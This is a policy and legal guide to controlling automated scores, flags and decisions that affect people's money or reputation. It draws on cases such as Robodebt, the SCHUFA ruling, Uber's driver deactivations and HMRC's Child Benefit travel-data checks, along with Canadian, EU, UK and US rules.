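# Governing automated recommendations that affect people's money or reputation: controls and failure cases

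## How an automated recommendation costs someone money or reputation

An automated recommendation is software output that a person or another program acts on, such as a score, a flag, a ranking, a price, a proposed decision or a statement about someone. Banks act on such outputs when they refuse credit or freeze an account, insurers when they set a premium or deny a claim, and public agencies when they stop a benefit or demand money back. Even a routine check can affect many people. In 2025 the UK tax authority suspended Child Benefit payments as it opened 23,794 enquiries prompted by travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 38% of investigated matches were confirmed as ineligible.

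Organisations often fail to distinguish a system's output from the decision based on it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They present these terms as their own, not as an established standard. In a loan application, the prediction might be a 12% chance of default and the recommendation might be to refuse the loan. The decision is the bank's refusal, and the execution is sending the letter to the applicant. In practice, the prediction can determine all the later steps. If a bank refuses everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, the prediction already works as a recommendation, even if the bank doesn't call it one.

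### From data to consequence

Most such systems work in six steps. Data about a person goes into a rule or model, which produces an output. A cut-off determines which outputs lead to action. A human or another program takes the action, and the affected person bears the consequence.

Australia's Robodebt scheme went through all six. The Department of Human Services launched it in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The data were the earnings that recipients had reported for each fortnight and the annual earnings on file at the Australian Taxation Office. The rule spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights of the year. The output was the difference between that average and the reported earnings, and the scheme treated an average above the reported figure as a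 sign of under-reporting. The department then invited the recipient to disprove it, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax record correctly shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, which makes it falsely appear that the person hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in all. The department would then ask the person to repay whatever benefit they would not have received with that income.

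Averaging works for a person on a steady salary, but many benefit recipients had earnings that varied widely from fortnight to fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia's Royal Commission into the scheme concluded that the results were "frequently inaccurate" and that the method did not comply with social security law. Recipients also had to find the evidence themselves, for income years going back to 2010–11. *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimated that the programme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

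An error can enter at any of the six steps, and the fix depends on which one. If the records are out of date, the system needs better data. If a cut-off flags too many people, it needs to move. Sometimes the flag is a reasonable basis for asking a question, and the error is that the deployer stopped the money before asking.

### A plain rule can do as much harm as a learned model

Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in the trade publication IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". A data match, which compares two lists and flags the people whose entries disagree, can be even simpler.

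*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an insurer whose system analyses drivers' social media posts. The system extracts words and sentiment, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", turns the class into a risk score and bases the premium on that score. This model is far more elaborate than division by 26 and far harder for a customer to check, but in both cases the result determines how much the person is charged.

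Much of the harm in both comes from scale, because a faulty rule repeats its error in every file that meets its conditions, whereas a clerk who misreads a payslip harms one claimant. The ICO gives out-of-date data as an example of an error that can quickly affect large numbers of people.

One advantage of a plain rule is that people can read it, but this helps only if someone with the power to object does so before the rule runs. Staff, auditors and lawyers could have seen what averaging would do to someone with irregular work, but the department went ahead anyway. Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, argues that the scheme's conflict with long-standing welfare policies, which encouraged people to take part-time and casual work, should have been obvious from the start.

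Legal definitions of automated decision-making do not always cover the systems that cause harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, counts predefined rules and programmed logic as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). UK law protects people against a narrower set of outcomes. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 concerns a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly significant effect, and treats it as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. Under that test, a payment system that rejects a type of card the shop chose not to accept is not making a decision, because it only applies the shop's rule.

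That draft was not yet final in August 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It leaves room for argument about whether a bare eligibility rule falls within the legal definition, so a deployer that lists only the systems inside that definition may leave out some that can empty a person's account.

### Who builds, who uses, who reviews

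The developer builds the recommendation system, and the deployer uses it to decide about people. The reviewer must approve, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect, or reconsider it afterwards. The affected person is the individual or business whose money or reputation is at stake.

One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as the Department of Human Services was. The ICO addresses its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) to organisations that deploy a vendor's tool as well as to those that build their own. Under the draft, a developer does not count as a reviewer, because design ends long before the system handles a particular person's case and so is not meaningful involvement in the decision. The affected person usually has the least information of the four parties and, when dealing with a public agency, often has no other provider to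 turn to.

Deployers combine software and people in three ways:

- The system acts alone. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software weighs a customer's spending and repayment history and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. Staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result.
- A person approves first. An insurer's software might propose to deny a claim, with nothing sent to the customer until a claims handler agrees.
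- A person decides, with the output as advice. The ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee's repeated lateness. The HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

A claims handler who approves a system's denials needs a reason to stop one, whereas an HR manager who takes a system's advice needs a reason to act on it. This difference can disappear under pressure of work, when the manager signs whatever the system flags. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's suggestions. It advises deployers to treat a system as if it ran on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

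Official counts are a poor guide to how often this happens. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that in 2024, 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The ICO also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. That inference is reasonable, but organisations choose the label themselves, and it doesn't show how closely anyone checks the recommendations.

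### Why most flags can be wrong

A system that looks for fraud or error can produce false positives, in which a person is wrongly flagged, refused or accused, and false negatives, in which it misses a real case. The number of each depends on the system's quality and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that really involve fraud or error.

Take an agency that checks 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its system catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

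| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are correct. The system's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 25%, and about three in four people on the list have done nothing wrong.

The result surprises people because 5% sounds small. But that 5% applies to 98,000 correct claims, while the 80% applies to only 2,000 wrong ones. The general formula is:

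precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × share falsely flagged)

If 10% of claims were wrong and nothing else changed, precision would rise to 64%, and if only 0.5% were wrong, it would fall to about 7%. The same software can therefore be fairly reliable for one group of claimants and nearly useless for another. A buyer who hears of a "5% false positive rate" should ask whether that means 5% of correct claims or 5% of flags. In the example, the software flags 5% of correct claims, and 75% of its flags are mistaken.

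Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in the table handles 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or 94.7%, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60% of wrong claims but falsely flags just 1% of correct ones. Flags drop to 2,180, precision rises to 55%, and the number of people wrongly flagged falls from 4,900 to 980, but the system misses 800 wrong claims instead of 400. The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 25% may be good enough to justify a second look at a file, where a wrong flag takes up a few minutes of staff time, but it is a poor basis for stopping 6,500 people's income on the same day.

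Some of these errors go undetected. An agency that investigates only the claims it flags will not find the 400 it missed, so it needs to investigate a random sample of all claims to learn the true base rate. Lenders can miss the opposite error, because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay that loan, and the bank may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

The two errors also harm different people. If a benefits agency misses a wrong claim, the public loses money, but if it flags a correct one, the claimant may lose income for weeks. The ICO observes that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often bear the costs instead of the organisations that deploy the systems. An agency that checks only its own accounts will miss the harm to claimants, such as rent they could not pay.

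### Losing money and losing a good name

Deployers can usually repay financial losses because they know how much they owe and to whom, but repayment can take years. The Australian government refunded or cancelled Robodebt debts, and in 2022 group members in a class action received about A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Group members who chose an individual assessment can expect payments to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

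A household that does not receive a benefit payment on time may miss the rent, fall into arrears and pay charges that paying the original sum later does not cover. The ICO's *Harm in complaints* gives the example of a bank that wrongly charges a customer a fee. The harm may be low if the customer has enough money and the fee causes no worry, but high if the error leads to missed payments or additional charges. The size of the error is therefore a weak guide to the harm, which depends heavily on how much money the affected person has in reserve and how fast the deployer pays.

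Damage to a reputation is harder to reverse than a financial error because other people remember and record it. Once a deployer passes on a flag or an accusation, the recipients may repeat it to people the deployer has never heard of. *Accountability and justice* reports that under Robodebt, authorities pursued about 381,000 people, often through private debt collection agencies. Outside firms therefore came to treat those people as debtors. A department can quickly set a debt to zero in its own ledger, but it cannot erase the impression left on a collector or on a relative who opened the letter.

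Harm to a person's reputation is also hard to measure in money. An employer who passes over an applicant, or a supplier who stops offering credit, may give no reason, so the person cannot show how much they lost because of the accusation. Australia's Attorney-General told parliament that Robodebt's most significant cost "cannot be measured in dollars and cents", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*. The Attorney-General was attacking the previous government and meant the scheme's human toll, not reputation alone.

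Many recommendations harm both a person's finances and their reputation. The ICO's draft lists creditworthiness under financial circumstances and trust ratings under reputation, but a bad credit record raises the cost of borrowing and lowers a person's standing with every lender who reads it. A fraud flag that freezes an account stops the customer's payments that day. If the bank shares the flag, unfreezing the account does not repair the harm outside the bank's control.

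A deployer first has to decide which recommendations need control, and how much, and test whether the evidence supports the action. It then has to set the threshold for human approval, give the reviewer real power to change the outcome, explain decisions to the people affected, and hear their appeals. Accusations that damage someone's reputation and systems that trade, set prices or buy need further limits. Every system needs someone ready to notice failure, stop the system, and pay for the harm.

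## Deciding which recommendations need control, and how much

A deployer needs a list of its automated recommendations before it can decide how tightly to control them. The easiest way to build the list is for staff to identify every kind of refusal, price change, payment stop, account closure and report to an outside body, then trace each one back to the output that a person or another program acted on. Starting from a register of AI systems would miss a spreadsheet formula, a vendor's score inside a purchased product, or a data match like the one behind Robodebt.

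The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a useful checklist for deciding which outputs need control. It covers scores, classifications, data matches, recommended options and summaries of a client's file, even when an officer makes the final decision. It also covers intermediate steps, such as sorting applications by complexity using criteria the software generated.

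Each use of an output needs its own entry. A bank might use one risk score both to set card limits and to close accounts, and an error of the same size does far more damage when the bank is closing accounts.

### Sorting the list into tiers

Five facts about each entry determine how much control it needs.

- **Size of loss.** The deployer should judge this by what a customer with little in reserve would lose. The ICO's draft guidance warns that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for some of them. Unless a deployer can confidently tell those people apart, the ICO advises it to apply the legal safeguards to everyone.
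- **Reversibility.** This covers how long a full correction takes, and whether anyone outside the organisation has already acted on the error.
- **Number of people.** An error rate of 0.5% across 200,000 decisions means 1,000 wrong ones.
- **Speed.** What matters is whether the consequence arrives before the person could object.
- **How closely staff follow it.** If a system recommended 500 refusals and staff issued 485 of them, they followed it 97% of the time. The system may be very good, or the staff may have stopped checking. Either way, the entry belongs in the same tier as a system that acts alone.

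An average of the five would hide the worst of them. A simple alternative is to let loss and reversibility set the starting tier, then move the entry up one tier if at least two of three things are true: it affects more than 10,000 people a year, it takes effect before they can object, or staff follow it more than 95% of the time. A hypothetical bank might get this result:

| Output | Loss and reversibility | People a year | Takes effect | Staff follow it | Starting tier | Final tier |
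|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which staff answer complaints | Short delay, easily fixed | 2,000 | Within hours | 60% | Low | Low |
| Whether to offer a higher credit limit | Missed offer, easily fixed | 200,000 | In seconds | No staff involved | Low | Moderate |
| Refusal of a personal loan | Dearer borrowing, partly fixable | 30,000 | In minutes | 97% | Moderate | High |
| Freeze on suspicion of fraud | No access to wages; missed rent | 5,000 | In seconds | No staff involved | High | Very high |
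| Report of a customer to a shared fraud database | Refusals by other banks, hard to undo | 600 | Next day | 99% | Very high | Very high |

The cut-offs are illustrative, and each organisation has to choose its own. The fraud report is in the top tier, although it affects the fewest people, because the bank cannot take back what other banks have read. The credit-limit offer affects the most people and involves no staff, but it needs only moderate control because a customer who misses an offer can ask for one.

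The tier then determines how much work the deployer must do. For a low-tier output, it may be enough to keep the entry up to date and check a sample of results. A moderate-tier output also needs testing before launch and an easy way for customers to complain. In the upper tiers, a person normally decides before anything happens to the customer, and outsiders review the system before senior management allows it to run. Where waiting for a person would itself cause harm, as with some fraud freezes, the deployer needs to set a very short time limit on the automatic action.

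### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government requires its departments to do this kind of sorting. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and must publish the final result.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (version dated 28 May 2026) has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, measure what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage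 puts the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who takes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must | Deputy head of the department |
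| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must | Treasury Board |

The score bands are current, but the last two columns follow the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government's proposed revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV, and added approval by an assistant deputy minister at levels I and II. The directive was amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2026 tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level, but a department should take the exact duties from the amended directive.

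Other deployers can copy several strengths of the model. Departments have to score a system before they build it, when the design is still easy to change. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the 2023 text, at least one outside expert with no stake in the project reviews a system at levels II and III, and at least two review it at level IV.

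Because the tool adds points together, it gives too little weight to severe harm in one area. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is level II. In practice a harmful system would also get points for using personal data, but a deployer should still let one very bad answer set a minimum tier.

The deduction can also move a system below the level at which a human must make the decision. If the percentage is the final score divided by 169, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it in level II. Some of the deduction is justified, because good data checks reduce errors. But consultations also earn points, and they don't help a claimant whose benefit is stopped by mistake.

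The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A team that has never studied how long a wrong decision takes to reverse can therefore score lower than a team that has. A deployer building its own version should instead give an unknown answer the highest score until someone finds the right answer.

Whether the directive covers a system matters as much as how the system scores. The directive covers rule-based software, but the scope guide leaves out systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. Income averaging is better read as falling inside the directive, because no statute prescribed it and it replaced an officer's judgement about whether someone had under-reported earnings, though a department could try to describe it as a mere calculation. Other exclusions are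 clearer. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, and it applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department has significantly modified them.

### The European ban and its exceptions

A deployer's own tiers do not replace its legal duties, and a system in a low tier can still fall under a strict law. In Europe the main one is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It applies when three conditions are met:

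1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.
3. The decision has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must also let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

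The exceptions are narrower than they look. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing point out that a loan applicant who refused consent would probably lose out, so consent would not be freely given or valid. They think lenders could arguably rely on the contract exception. Public bodies will usually need a specific law, and the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes a law may authorise.

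### When a score is itself a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to credit agencies. The court rejected their long-standing argument that they only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. The data protection commissioner of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing the score was itself an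 automated decision.

The EU court held that producing the score was itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to close a legal gap. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind OQ's score to her, and the lender could not do so because it did not know the logic.

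A score's legal status therefore depends on what its buyer does with it. Suppose one lender refuses everyone who scores below 90%, while another treats the same score as one of ten factors and often lends to people who score 85%. The agency that produces the score is making automated decisions when it supplies the first lender but not the second. Verfassungsblog notes that this is hard to apply, because an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score.

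Boardman and Lölfing call the ruling's factual premise "questionable" because, in their experience, contracts between agencies and lenders typically forbid lenders to rely on the score alone. They also think commentators have overstated what the ruling means for other suppliers of predictive software. Their point about the contracts is reasonable, but a contract term does not show what loan officers do. The share of cases in which officers follow the score is better evidence, and a deployer that has tiered its systems will already have that figure.

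Later cases have raised the same issue. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, reports that Austria's data protection authority found in September 2025 that automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### Permission with safeguards in the UK

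The UK started from the same Article 22 but has replaced it. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026 and calls the new rules a "permission but with safeguards regime". Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted them into the UK GDPR as Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A applies to much the same decisions as the old rule, but a UK deployer no longer has to fit a significant, solely automated decision into one of three exceptions. Under Article 22C, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

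Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated decisions. A deployer that uses sensitive data needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. Deployers also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved public-interest purposes for which organisations need not weigh their interests against the individual's.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. A system could therefore move into or out of the regime without any change to its software, so a deployer's one-time classification could become wrong.

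### Other triggers with dates attached

Several other regimes use broader or different tests. Under Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, the test is whether an output can "materially influence" a decision. A score can do that even when a person makes the final choice, so adding a human reviewer does not necessarily exempt a system from the law.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from the same date. The state's privacy agency approved them on 24 July 2025. The National Law Review's *What You Need to Know About California's Finalized CCPA Amendments* (2025) describes the rules as covering technology that makes or substantially influences decisions about consumers. A business whose staff take part in decisions should check the regulation's own definition, because a small difference in wording could determine whether it has to comply.

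The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use and lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to this postponement on 29 June 2026. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to a lender's automatic refusals.

### What US bank guidance leaves out

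American banks have sorted their models by risk for years under supervisory guidance from 2011. Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

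SR 26-2 asks banks to match their oversight to a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks get more weight. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

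This definition measures what matters to the bank. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a model that selects 3,000 small accounts for closure each year. The accounts might hold $6 million in total, or 0.012% of the bank's assets, so the bank's exposure is tiny. But the same decision belongs in the highest tier when judged by its effect on a customer who cannot receive wages or pay rent. A bank that wants to protect customers as well as itself needs a second measure, based on how much a wrong output harms them.

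The guidance also covers only some kinds of software. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving".

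One reason for drawing the line there is that statistical validation is of little use for a rule that always gives the same answer. Another is that methods built for credit models are poorly suited to software that writes free text. The guidance also tells banks to use their wider risk management to control anything it does not cover. But if model-risk staff do most of a bank's testing, a tool outside their remit may get no independent check.

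Robodebt's averaging rule would have fallen outside SR 26-2, because simple arithmetic is not a model under its definition. Banks should therefore have a separate check for every rule that can freeze an account or impose a charge, covering whether the rule is lawful and how it would treat customers in unusual circumstances.

The four regimes differ so much in scope that a system can be covered by one but not another. The table assumes that each regime applied to the organisation in question.

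| System | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A–22D | Canada's directive | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule that sends out debts with no reviewer | Probably covered | Arguable, as a person set the rule | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Credit score that a lender follows almost every time | Covered, after SCHUFA | Covered if no one is meaningfully involved | Covered | Covered |
| Statistical fraud score that an officer weighs with other evidence | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
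| AI-written summary that an officer uses to decide a claim | Not covered if the officer really decides | Not covered if the officer really decides | Covered | Not covered |

Canada's test is the broadest of the four because it also covers software that only assists a decision. That makes it the best for building the initial list, even for an organisation with no connection to Canada.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

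The largest fine so far for automated decisions was over the suspension of Uber drivers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings in Europe and suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Toby Sterling, Reuters) gives two examples of behaviour the software could flag: taking a needless detour to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension and, according to the regulator, to permanent removal.

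The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber another €824,990,000 for the automated decisions.

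The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which follows the conditions of Article 22. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations at issue, so they were solely automated. The effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. PPC Land reports a separate finding that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the automated decisions worked. The authority said Uber has since stopped the practice.

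Uber told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent removals for low ratings, which contradicts the regulator. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That figure covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out every temporary suspension, including those for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can matter to someone who pays for a car by the week. The authority has not published its own count of affected drivers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people lost income or for how long.

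The size of the fine reflects Uber's revenue more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum is roughly €1.78 billion and the fine is a little under half of that.

Uber said on the day of the announcement that it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has done so. Its challenges to the 2023 and 2024 fines were also still open at that point, and the new appeal may take years. The fine could be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

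For platform workers, EU law now goes beyond Article 22. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so a platform needs to check the rules in each country where it operates.

### Ban with exceptions, or permission with safeguards?

Under the UK's current rules, Uber could probably have let software suspend drivers' accounts, because driver ratings are not normally sensitive data. It would have had to tell drivers and give them a way to reach a person and contest the result. The finding that it did not inform drivers properly could still have led to a penalty.

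The European Commission proposed moving in a similar direction on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land describes the proposal as turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would help a lender relying on the contract exception, because a customer could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary simply because a loan officer was available.

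The rewrite of Article 22 was still a proposal when PPC Land covered the Uber fine in August 2026. The amendments that EU governments approved that June changed the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

The best case for permitting solely automated decisions is that many are quick, easy to correct and often welcome. A customer who asks for a higher credit limit may prefer an answer in seconds to a wait for a loan officer. Delay can also do harm, since a thief may empty an account while a bank waits for someone to approve a freeze. A ban can encourage bad practice, because a company can try to escape it by paying someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. Supporters of permission would rather spend that money on people who handle challenges, where the customer has new information to offer. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes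 the ICO's summary of the UK reform as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Supporters of the ban reply that a challenge comes too late for someone whose income has already stopped. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the drivers lost their income through Uber "from one moment to the next". A right to challenge also depends on people knowing they have it, and PPC Land cites a survey by the authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. Under a ban, the company has to justify the automation before using it. The regulator could act against Uber because no human had been involved, without having to prove that the software was wrong about each driver.

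The ban is sounder in principle than it has been in practice. Article 22 was in force throughout the period for which the authority fined Uber, and the fine came six years after the first complaint. The UK rules permitting automated decisions are less than a year old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

The two systems also overlap more than their names suggest, because a European company that relies on contract or consent must offer much the same safeguards as a British one. They differ most where no exception applies, and which system is better there depends on the decision. If a credit-limit offer is wrong, a good right of challenge can undo almost all the harm. It does much less for a driver who has missed a week's pay, so a deployer has good reason to require a person's approval before such decisions take effect, even where the law would let the software act alone.

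## Testing whether the evidence supports the action

An output's tier indicates how much control it needs, but not whether it is right. If the data behind a flag measure the wrong thing, even a careful reviewer who sees only those data will approve the mistake. A deployer should run five tests before a flag can stop a payment or create a debt.

1. Do the data measure what the decision depends on? Staff should write the condition in the law or contract next to the field that stands in for it. A flight booking does not prove that someone travelled, and a long trip does not prove that they moved abroad.
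2. Does a second source agree? It has to come from somewhere else. Two flags based on the same airline record are one piece of evidence.
3. How often are the flags right? In a pilot, staff fully investigate a random sample of flags while payments continue, and work out the precision. With 400 flags, the result will usually be within 5 percentage points of the true figure, and with 100 flags, within 10.
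4. Has anything changed since the pilot? New data, a longer date range, a dropped check or less experienced staff can all change the precision, so each calls for a fresh pilot, even a small one.
5. Who bears the errors? A good overall result can hide a group for whom nearly every flag is wrong, so staff need to work out the error rates for each group separately.

A pilot should count people who never reply separately from people shown by the evidence to be ineligible. Someone may not reply because they have moved abroad, but also because the letter got lost or the form was too hard. If the deployer treats every unanswered letter as a correct flag, a harder form will make the software look more accurate.

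### HMRC's 2024 pilot

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a pilot before it used travel records to suspend Child Benefit on a large scale. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and parents who move abroad generally lose the right to it. HMRC relied on parents to report the move, and it might hear nothing from a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday.

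The National Audit Office reports that, in the pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared these with airline passenger data and identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed their flight.

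HMRC therefore used payroll records as a second source. Experienced staff searched them for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, and this cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656, asked them for evidence, and found 2,245 (61%) ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. But the other 39% of those suspended, 1,411 families, were eligible and went without the benefit while they proved their case. The 61% may also include people who didn't reply, since HMRC ended their payments too. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, so those running a pilot need to follow its cases until the appeals are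 over.

### Three changes without a new pilot

HMRC started the full rollout in August 2025, after changing the process in three ways.

HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. A workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the decision in May 2025. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave a different emphasis in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He told MPs that the aim was to streamline the process and that staff had wrongly judged the effect would be immaterial.

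The travel data now went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout began, because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as before. The steady match rate did not mean the flags were still right, since HMRC could now question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born.

HMRC also sent a 73-question form to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which it believes was most of them. HMRC had not tested this form, and the one used in the pilot had 14 questions.

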